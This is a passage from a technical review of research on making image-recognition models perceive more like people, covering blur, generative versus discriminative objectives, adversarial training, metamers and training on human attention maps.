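People in the benchmark experiments saw sharp pictures, but the optics of their eyes blurred the images and early neural processing removed more detail. This loss can be measured through contrast sensitivity, the reciprocal of the faintest contrast that people can detect in a pattern of a given fineness. With brief exposures, sensitivity shifts towards coarse patterns. Wolff and colleagues used measurements published in 1979 to calculate the sensitivity curve for the benchmark's 200-millisecond exposures. The Gaussian blur that fitted the curve best had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that gave the highest error consistency. Filtering the images with the curve instead of a Gaussian gave a score of 0.365.

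This agreement is good evidence because the curve comes from experiments on striped patterns that involved no object recognition. On this account, the blur gives the model roughly the information that people had, and the model needs no new way of recognising objects. The account also predicts that the best blur is weaker when people look for longer. Wolff and colleagues did not test this, partly because people with more time make too few mistakes for a reliable comparison.

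A less interesting process may also contribute. Since a difference in accuracy caps kappa, it may have helped that blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to exactly the human 72%. To see how accuracy limits the score, one can rewrite the formula for kappa as

$$\kappa = \frac{2(r - pq)}{p + q - 2pq},$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy, $q$ the person's, and $r$ the share of images that both get right. For a fixed $p$, the model can raise kappa only by raising $r$. Its best strategy is therefore to be right on the images that most people get right, with a small adjustment for differences in accuracy between the people. Wolff and colleagues worked out this ideal set of answers for every possible accuracy in every condition, then combined the conditions into a frontier of the best attainable scores. Error consistency can reach at most 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and it falls towards zero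 as accuracy approaches 100%. The maximum is well above the human ceiling of 0.43, but the calculation uses the human answers themselves, so the frontier is a mathematical limit and not a realistic target.

Matching human accuracy cannot explain the whole gain. In the scores that Jaini and colleagues list, a large vision transformer and a ResNeXt (a relative of ResNet) have accuracies of 71% and 70% but error consistencies of only 0.22 and 0.24. The blurred OpenCLIP must therefore also be failing on more of the images that people get wrong. A useful test would be to lower OpenCLIP's accuracy by the same six points with some other alteration and measure how much error consistency rises. Wolff and colleagues tried removing coarse patterns instead of fine ones, which gave low scores, but it also reduced accuracy much more.

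Low resolution explains the generators' error consistency better than their shape bias. Imagen was the only generator with a record error consistency, and it is the one that shrinks its input to 64 pixels. Stable Diffusion takes images 512 pixels wide and Parti 256, so both enlarge the benchmark's pictures. Shrinking the input therefore can't explain why both had a shape bias above 90%. Both models compress images internally, which might discard some texture. Their single prompt may also have helped, as it did with CLIP, and so may their generative objective. Wolff and colleagues showed that low resolution is enough to produce scores like Imagen's in another model, but they had no results from Imagen on larger images, so they didn't show that it caused Imagen's scores.

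### Varying only the objective

None of these comparisons changes only the training objective of an image model. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues tried to do this in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) with joint energy-based models, in which one network can learn both to classify images and to model them. The method comes from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) and starts from the scores that any classifier already computes.

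If $s_k(x)$ is the score of category $k$ for image $x$, the energy of the pair is $E(x,k) = -s_k(x)$. Low energy means that the image and the category go well together. The probability of the pair, and from it the probability of the image, are

$$p(x,k) = \frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images and categories add up to one. Dividing the first by the second gives the usual softmax. The network can therefore use the differences between scores to classify and their overall level to express how probable an image is. Adding 5 to every score of an image leaves its category probabilities unchanged but makes the image about 148 times as probable relative to the others.

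Nobody can compute $Z$, since it involves every possible image, so training relies on generated images instead. The procedure takes stored samples and moves each one towards lower energy in 20 small, slightly random steps. It then adjusts the network to lower the energy of real photographs and raise that of the generated images. Once real and generated images have similar energies, the network has a rough model of what photographs look like.

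The mixed objective, which training tries to maximise, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \, \frac{\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_D\rVert}{\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_G\rVert} \, \mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_D .$$

$\mathcal{L}_D$ is the average log-probability of the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}_G$ is that of the image. The fraction rescales the image term so that both terms influence the network about equally before $\alpha$ weights them. The network learns only to classify when $\alpha = 0$, and only to model images when $\alpha = 1$. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions of a Wide ResNet, a wider variant of ResNet, increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the four benchmarks based on ImageNet, the network received images compressed by a frozen autoencoder, a separate model that can also decode them again.

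| Benchmark | What people did | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | Marked the regions that identify an object | 0.3 |
| Gloss | Rated how glossy 50 computer-generated surfaces looked | 0.5 |
| Model-vs-human | Named altered photographs | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Cue-conflict images | Named images with conflicting shape and texture | about 0.5–0.6 |
| BAPPS | Compared distorted image patches with the originals | 0.6 |
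| CIFAR-10H | Named small photographs, about 51 people per image | 0.8 |

In 2021 Katherine Storrs and colleagues reported that a generative model predicted people's gloss ratings better than a classifier did, but the two models had different designs. With the Wide ResNet used for both objectives, pure classification predicted gloss ratings better than pure image modelling, and an even mixture predicted them better than both of the 2021 models. On BAPPS, the network with $\alpha = 0.6$ agreed best with people about which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. It scored 57.5% on detecting just-noticeable distortions, close to the best classifier's 58.4%. On CIFAR-10H, which compares a model's probabilities with the spread of people's answers, a mostly generative mixture matched that spread most closely without having trained on those answers. On model-vs-human, the mixtures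 had higher error consistency than pure classification or pure image modelling, but lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

### How firm the intermediate optimum is

Chang Ortega and colleagues emphasise that neither extreme was the best on any benchmark. By itself this is weak evidence, because nine of the 11 networks are mixtures. If $\alpha$ made no difference and the benchmarks were independent, a mixture would still win all six about 30% of the time. The shape of the curves between the extremes is more informative, but each point on them averages only two or three training runs. The best value of $\alpha$ for each benchmark, and the researchers' explanations for why it differs between benchmarks, are therefore tentative.

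The purely generative network ($\alpha = 1$) is also at a disadvantage, because it never learns from labels and three of the benchmarks require it to name objects. Gloss and BAPPS are fairer tests because they use the network's internal representation. Even on these, the network may do badly because energy-based training is unstable. On gloss it did noticeably worse than the mixtures, while the generative model from 2021 remained competitive.

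The results for shape bias are harder to interpret. Chang Ortega and colleagues write that shape bias rises monotonically with $\alpha$, reaching nearly 0.7 in the best mixtures, which would put the most human-like network on this measure at or near the generative end. Elsewhere they liken the cue-conflict results to those on ClickMe, which rise and then fall. Part of the explanation is that the score at $\alpha = 1$ means little, because that network's final layer is untrained and random. They also define the best network by its distance from people on a plot that includes accuracy as well as shape bias, so shape bias could increase up to $\alpha = 0.9$ while falling accuracy moves the optimum towards the middle.

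The name of the mixtures can also mislead, because an equal sum of the two log-probabilities is the log-probability of image and label together, and maximising that is a standard way to train a generative classifier. The rescaling keeps $\alpha = 0.5$ from matching this objective exactly, but the middle of the range is closer than $\alpha = 1$ to what Jaini and colleagues tested. The success of the mixtures is therefore compatible with an advantage for generative classifiers. Li and colleagues, by contrast, gained nothing by adding $p(x)$ to a text classifier. In their model, the label played no part in predicting the words, whereas in a joint energy-based model the same category scores determine both probabilities.

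The autoencoder might have been responsible for some of the agreement with people. Chang Ortega and colleagues therefore tested the autoencoder's representation on its own, without the Wide ResNet, which consistently did worse than the mixtures. They also trained a classifier directly on pixels, and it had nearly the same accuracy as the compressed version with $\alpha = 0$. More importantly, all 11 networks for a given benchmark received the same input, so resolution can't explain the differences between them. Other settings may have varied a little, because they report ranges for the learning rate and added noise, and they let the most generative networks train for longer.

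In a further experiment, they altered cue-conflict images at test time using the procedure that generates images during training. Each step lowers the image's energy, which makes it a more probable photograph according to the network. This raised shape bias without retraining for $\alpha$ of 0.3 or more, but had almost no effect for $\alpha = 0$. The researchers conclude that generative training gives the network a preference for coherent shapes, but they also observe that the steps weaken fine texture, as blurring does. Showing the network with $\alpha = 0$ the images altered by the other networks would help to separate the two explanations. If its shape bias rose as much, the loss of texture would be enough to explain the effect.

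### Faces, and the limits of the two labels

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) also kept the architecture constant. They trained six VGG-16 networks with different objectives and training images, and compared the networks with 864 people who ranked pairs of faces by how different they looked. Two networks learned to identify faces, one from real photographs and one from computer-generated faces. Two more learned to compress and reconstruct the same kinds of faces. The fifth learned to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting that produced a computer-generated face (inverse rendering). The sixth learned to classify ordinary objects.

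On randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six networks predicted people's rankings about equally well. Guo and colleagues then searched for pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed. On these pairs, the reconstruction network trained on real photographs matched people clearly better than the one trained on computer-generated faces, although both had the same objective. The inverse-rendering network matched people better than both other networks trained on computer-generated faces. On realistic faces, the network trained to identify faces in real photographs matched people best. Across the experiments, the networks trained on inverse rendering, face identification and object classification matched people most robustly.

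Reconstruction and inverse rendering both require a model to account for the whole face, but one did much better than the other when both learned from computer-generated faces. Knowing whether an objective is generative or discriminative is therefore not enough to predict agreement with people, and the training images can matter as much as the objective. Agreement also depends on how it is measured. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) compared the internal representations of diffusion models with 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments. According to Chang Ortega and colleagues, it found that the diffusion models were no closer to people than standard ImageNet classifiers.

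Jaini and colleagues compared complete systems, so their results cannot show which part of a generator makes its answers human-like. Wolff and colleagues changed only the test images. Their result removes the main reason to credit Imagen's error consistency to its objective, but it can't show that objectives don't matter, because they never varied the objective. Chang Ortega and colleagues did vary it, and found moderate effects in fairly small networks. To connect the two findings, one could test all 11 of these networks on blurred images. If the mixtures lost their advantage over the pure classifier, the generative term would mainly have trained them to ignore fine detail. Any remaining advantage would have to come from something that blurring doesn't provide.

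## Training against adversarial perturbations

Adversarial training targets whatever the network currently relies on, while blur and noise hide fine detail whether or not the network uses it. The method builds on the discovery that a change too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify a photograph with high confidence. To compute such a change, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. This change, called an adversarial perturbation, is direct evidence that the network responds to a difference that people don't see.

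### One training step

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ is an image with label $y$, $L$ is the loss and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations $\delta$. Some versions of $S$ limit the change to any single colour value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Others limit the square root of the sum of all the squared changes (the $\ell_2$ norm).

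A training step begins with a batch of photographs. The software adds a small random perturbation to each one and works out how the loss depends on every pixel. It then moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds the limit, the software pulls it back to the nearest allowed perturbation:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

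Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed range. After several rounds, often three to ten, training updates the weights once to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed. With seven rounds per batch, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

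The labels stay the same because the researchers assume that nothing in $S$ would change a person's answer. This assumption is the only information about human perception that the method uses.

The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, with no outliers. Their best network for CIFAR-10 classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks.

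### Why networks use patterns that people ignore

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial example to show how imperceptible patterns can be useful. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each an independent random number with a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is barely better than guessing. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the correct sign 99.9% of the time.

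If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, so adversarial training would make a classifier rely on that feature, which gives 95% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the trade-off in this example, because a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary cases can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

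Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real photographs contain such patterns too. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

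A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but it stops being reliable when the image is adversarially perturbed. Ordinary training rewards the use of robust and non-robust features alike, so a network can learn to rely on non-robust ones unless the training is changed to discourage it.

To test whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, they might perturb a photograph of a bird slightly until a standard network classified it as a truck, then label it "truck". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's animals into nine groups.

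| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with the new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with the new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every bird in the training set is labeled "truck", a network that learns what birds look like will classify real birds as trucks and score close to zero. The network could reach 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations. With random labels, visible features of the new category that the perturbation added might explain a small part of the score.

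Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite dataset, which keeps only robust features. For each original image, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until an adversarially trained network gave the two nearly the same representation, then labeled the adjusted photograph with the original image's label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way did well on both normal and attacked photographs. When they built the dataset with a standard network instead, the network trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness.

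However, not every adversarial perturbation exploits a real pattern. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite perturbations Preetum Nakkiran constructed that cannot teach a new network to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### Changing what people see

The two main tests of shape use give conflicting results on whether adversarial training increases it, but researchers have also looked for changes in perception in other ways. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The plots looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible features for adversarially trained, or robust, networks. The researchers then attacked the networks with perturbations far larger than those used in training. The altered images often looked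 like members of another category if they came from a robust network, and like noisy copies of the original if they came from a standard one.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the first until a network represented it almost exactly like the second. With a standard ResNet-50, the adjusted photograph usually still looked like the first, but with a robust ResNet-50 it came to resemble the second. The robust network also gave this result when they started from random noise, and for photographs of categories that were not in the training data.

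These results show that the representation itself changed, not just the readout. But the researchers themselves judged that the images look right. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about the human alignment of robust networks rested mostly on visualisations and needed experiments with people.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran such experiments with 119 people. They used a standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones, trained with $\ell_2$ limits of 1, 3 and 10. They used each network to alter photographs from nine animal groups, either away from the correct answer or towards a chosen wrong one. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of the nine group names.

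The changes had an $\ell_2$ size of up to 30, which at most typically alters each of an image's 150,528 colour values by about 8% of the full range. Random changes of this size don't affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But when the network trained with a limit of 3 guided the changes, people stopped giving the original answer about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes guided by the standard network had little effect, as did blending in a photograph of the target category up to the same limit. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference to how often people abandoned the original answer.

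People can see these alterations, unlike ordinary adversarial perturbations. They are ten times larger than the perturbations used in the network's training, and they add visible parts of the new animal. The experiment shows that the most efficient way to change a robust network's answer from "dog" to "cat" is to alter features that people also use to tell the two apart. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the network correctly predicted which changes would alter people's answers. The match was incomplete, since people needed changes about twice as large to be misled as often as a second robust network.

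Changes guided by the network trained with a limit of 10 were less effective than those guided by the network trained with a limit of 3, so more robustness was not always better. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports a similar peak at intermediate robustness, using a measure that compares a network's sensitivity to each pixel with the direction that would make the image more probable.

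Other researchers have used networks to make images that change human perception. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) describes altered human faces that both people and face-selective neurons in macaques categorised as monkey faces. *L-WISE* (2024) instead uses robust networks to strengthen the features of the correct category and so help people learn difficult distinctions.

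### Differences that the network misses

An adversarial perturbation reveals a difference that matters to the network but not to people. Networks can also miss differences that people notice. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that an observer treats as the same. Two different mixtures of light that look the same shade of yellow are metamers for a person. The synthetic images that Feather and colleagues made from noise are, for a network, metamers of the photographs they match.

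Late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels were also almost unrecognisable to people. So were those from networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which were no easier to recognise than a standard network's. Training on stylized images can therefore greatly increase a network's shape bias without making its invariances any more like those of human perception.

Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made the metamers more recognisable, whereas training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Smoothing a standard network's metamers also made them easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more. Even with adversarial training, metamers from late stages remained harder to recognise than photographs, although participants only had to choose among 16 categories.

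The degree of robustness doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was only 0.31 ($p = 0.099$). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust. The one that filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the one that began with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. This is possible because a robust network has to give the same answer to images that look alike to people, but it can still treat images that look different to people as alike.

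Feather and colleagues then tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks also mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, but recognised those of robust networks more easily. Across 219 stages of various networks, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks recognised. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities rather than replace them, since new ones would also have made the metamers hard for other networks to recognise.

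People might have blind spots of their own. Feather and colleagues argue that blind spots are not inevitable, because changes to training and design reduce them in models, which is reasonable but doesn't show that people have none. Nobody can compute a metamer from the activity of a person's brain, so researchers have begun to look for human metamers through behaviour. *MAME* describes a search guided by people's responses. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), viewers judged whether generated scenes were the same as the originals. They answered "same" more often when DreamSim, a similarity model trained on human judgments, also rated the two scenes as close.

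### Images on which robust networks disagree

The most demanding recent test comes from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched for images that two robust networks classify differently, both with high confidence. For networks $f$ and $g$ and categories $A$ and $B$, the search minimises

$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x),$$

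which approaches zero only if $f$ is nearly certain of $A$ and $g$ of $B$. Instead of editing pixels, it adjusts the input to an image generator, so every result contains something like an object. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 images from all pairings of four networks and eight categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each image.

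On images designed to make a network disagree with one of the others, the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, no network did much better than chance.

These scores are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. Two networks disagree about each image, and a person can agree with only one of them, so the four scores must average 50%. Four networks that resembled people equally well would each score about 50%, however close the resemblance. Reznik and colleagues correctly note that a single network with human-like preferences could have reached about 86%, and none did. The images also prove that all four networks are confidently wrong about many pictures that people find clear. But the search was designed to find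 such pictures, so the scores don't measure how common they are.

The results for 17 other robust networks are easier to interpret because those networks were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap may still overstate the usual difference, because the images were chosen to make similar networks disagree, not to make people disagree. The more robust networks among the 17 did not agree with people more often, which is similar to what Feather and colleagues had found with metamers.

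The study included no standard networks for comparison, so its results don't contradict the finding that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception. In earlier work on small images, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people mostly agreed with the robust network when a robust and a standard one disagreed. They also cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks were better than standard ones at controlling activity in the primate visual cortex.

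One reason for the remaining disagreement is that adversarial training only covers images very close to real photographs, and a picture that mixes features of a lion and a race car is far from any real photograph. The type of limit may also matter. The networks in the study were all trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, and Gaziv and colleagues found that such networks were significantly worse at changing people's answers than those trained with an $\ell_2$ limit.

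### Alien concepts or ordinary imperfection

Writers on AI safety disagree about what adversarial examples imply for more capable systems, a dispute Davis describes in a 2024 forum post, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. The worry is that a system may judge ordinary situations correctly but misjudge those found by a powerful search for situations the system rates highly. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by the usual methods would always contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical but receive the wrong label, and that more computing power would not remove them. Paul Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

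Davis considers the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues a clue supporting Christiano's view. One commenter replied that adversarial training only fixes particular symptoms, and that it requires a list of allowed attacks, which nobody could write for a superintelligent attacker. Another saw nothing alien in the errors, arguing that networks make different mistakes because their built-in tendencies aren't quite the same as those of human vision, and that networks become more like human vision as they grow.

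Ilyas and colleagues showed that standard networks can classify photographs using patterns that people ignore. Different networks learn similar patterns, which would explain why a perturbation made for one often fools another. In that sense, standard networks share something like an alien concept, and adversarial training discourages it. The errors that remain after adversarial training look more like imperfections of individual networks. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, pairs of the 17 additional networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. If they had shared an alien concept of a lion, they should have agreed with each other more.

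Yudkowsky's prediction, however, requires only that a search can find the errors, whether or not they are shared. Reznik and colleagues found them for every pair of networks and categories, using a search that needed only the networks' outputs. Robust networks also remain vulnerable to the small perturbations they were trained to resist. The best of the four was right on 79.7% of ordinary photographs, but only 62.3% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 1.6% of its range.

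## Training models to look where people look

Adversarial training uses hardly any information about human perception. Researchers can give a model more detailed human supervision by recording which parts of an image people look at or consider important, and training the model to rely on the same parts. To check whether this worked, they compare a map of the human data with a map computed from the model, and the measured agreement depends heavily on which maps they choose.

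### Gaze, marked regions and attention weights

Researchers use "attention" to mean three different things. One is gaze, which eye trackers record as fixations, the places where the eyes briefly rest. People tend to look at the centre of a picture and at conspicuous spots, even when those spots don't help them identify anything.

People can also mark the regions they think help identify an object. These deliberate judgments differ from what catches the eye. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) found that the marked regions were at best weakly related to maps of the conspicuous parts of the same images.

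To update its representation of one image patch, a vision transformer takes a weighted average of information from all the patches. The attention weights determine how much each patch contributes. A typical model does this 12 times in parallel in each of its 12 layers. A common way to summarize the weights, called attention rollout, averages them within each layer, adjusts for information that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results across layers. The resulting map shows which patches the information came from, but not how the model used it.

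### How attribution maps are computed

An attribution map estimates how much each region of an image contributed to a model's output. The simplest method uses the gradient. If $s_k$ is the score of category $k$ and $x_j$ is the value of pixel $j$, the map's value at that pixel is

$$\phi_j = \left|\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_j}\right| ,$$

which measures how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Another method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as the image gradually emerges from black. Occlusion blanks out one square at a time and records the change in the score.

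These maps are estimates because each method measures something slightly different. A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be near zero for a cat's ear even if removing the ear would change the model's answer. Occlusion removes the ear but leaves a hole unlike anything in the training images. If either ear is enough to identify the cat, blanking them out one at a time makes both seem unimportant.

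*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a misleading attribution map. The researchers trained networks to tell images with one cross from images with two. The position of a small box in the corner indicated the right answer during training but the wrong answer in the test. For one network, the researchers scrambled everything in the training images except the crosses, so it could not learn about the box. It did well on the test, yet its attribution maps still highlighted the box.

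*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser and sharper. A better match between a model's map and a human map may therefore partly reflect a cleaner gradient.

### Collecting human maps with ClickMe

The largest set of marked regions comes from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning what and where to attend*. The player sees an ImageNet photograph with the name of its category and paints over the parts most useful for recognising the object. A neural network classifies the object from only the painted parts, with each dab of the brush enlarged to roughly double its size. The player earns more points the sooner the network gets it right, and each round lasts at most seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, mostly marking the faces of animals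 and parts such as wheels and cockpits.

The 200 most frequent players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first, so they don't seem to have learned what helps the network rather than what helps people.

A separate experiment tested whether the marked regions are enough for people to recognise objects. Its 120 participants had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with most of the picture hidden. They reached their best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible when ClickMe maps determined which pixels were shown, but needed the whole picture when maps of conspicuous regions did. The regions marked by ClickMe maps are therefore enough for fast recognition, but the experiment doesn't prove that people rely only on them when they see the full photograph.

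To score a model, Linsley and colleagues rank an image's pixels by importance in the model's map and in the human map, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. They divide it by the average correlation between two players' maps of the same image:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho_{\text{model}}}{\rho_{\text{human}}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{human}} = 0.58 .$$

Two players' maps of two *different* images still had a correlation of 0.18, probably because most people mark something near the centre. A map that fits the image no better than that would score about 31%, which is a more realistic floor for this score than zero.

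Linsley and colleagues used the maps to train a ResNet-50 with an added attention module, which strengthens or weakens the network's activity at each location. An extra loss term pushed the module's output towards the human map. They trained several versions from scratch on about 329,000 image–map pairs:

| Network | Classification error | Map score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 44% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary layers trained on ClickMe maps | 61.3% | 31% |
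| With attention module, no human maps | 53.9% | 64% |
| With attention module, trained on boxes around the marked regions | 58.1% | 76% |
| With attention module, trained on ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 89% |

The detailed maps improved both accuracy and agreement. However, the extra loss term trained the module's output, so the score of 89% mainly shows that the training worked on new images. In the other rows, agreement and accuracy did not always change together. Training on boxes raised the map score but made the network less accurate than leaving the module unsupervised. Applying the human maps directly to the ordinary layers lowered the map score to the level expected for unrelated images but hardly changed the error.

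### The neural harmonizer

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) first compared the gradient maps of 84 networks with ClickMe maps. They divided each correlation by 0.66, the agreement between the average maps from two halves of the players, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. DenseNet121, a convolutional network, scored highest, at only 38%. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a BagNet with an accuracy of 63%.

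This trade-off remained when Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which averages out fine noise, so noisier gradients in the more accurate networks probably don't explain it. The scores are also low, as only 42 of the 84 networks did better than a baseline that used the average ClickMe map as the prediction for every image.

They then trained networks with the neural harmonizer, a loss that rewards a human-like gradient map as well as a correct answer:

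$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi))^{+} \big\rVert_2 \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2 .$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, so that the network doesn't have to match imprecise mouse strokes pixel by pixel. The function $z$ rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign discards values below the mean, which restricts the comparison to the most important regions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. For images without a human map, about 85% of ImageNet, training used only the classification and weight terms.

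Harmonizing raised a vision transformer's agreement score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 improved mostly in agreement. The harmonized networks also agreed better with the maps from an earlier game, Clicktionary, in which the player's partner was another person. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG16 and ResNet-50 reached their published accuracy when trained with the same recipe but without human maps. They report no such check for the vision transformer, so some of its accuracy gain could come from the recipe rather than the human maps.

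The training hardly changed the transformer's attention weights, although it greatly changed the other map. The correlation between attention rollout and ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the harmonized one. Fel and colleagues conclude that the training altered how the model turns visual information into a decision rather than where the model gathers it. A claim about a model's "attention" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers computed it.

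*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. The best match was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps without having been trained on any. The paper also describes later work in which harmonizing made networks' sensitivity to adversarial attacks more human-like and improved predictions of neurons' activity in a part of the monkey brain that responds to objects. Neither measure was part of the harmonizer's loss, so these results are stronger evidence than the maps alone that the network changed internally.

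### Fine-tuning on human fixations

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained attention weights directly. The human data came from SALICON, a set of 10,000 training images and 5,000 validation images with recordings of people's mouse movements, used as a substitute for eye tracking. Knights turned the recorded points for each image into a smooth map, then fine-tuned a vision transformer to make its attention rollout match the map. The fine-tuning changed only the attention layers, which contain about a third of the model's parameters. A second term in the loss penalised any change in the model's final summary of the image, which the readout uses to produce the answer.

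As a control, Knights trained another copy on shuffled pairs, in which each image came with the map of a different image. This copy could learn general habits, such as favouring the centre, but not where people look in a particular picture.

The study used five measures of agreement. Three compare the whole maps by their correlation, overlap and KL divergence. The other two measure how far the model's attention at the fixated points exceeds its average, and how often a fixated pixel has more attention than another pixel. The model trained on matched pairs beat both the original and the control on all five, so it had learned something about individual images.

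Knights also tested for three tendencies of human attention. Per unit of area, people attend more to living things than to other objects, and more to small objects than to large ones. They also concentrate their attention on a few places. The first two rows below give these two differences, and the last gives the entropy of the attention map, which is higher when attention is more spread out.

| | People | Original model | Shuffled pairs | Matched pairs |
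|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for living things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Spread of attention (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

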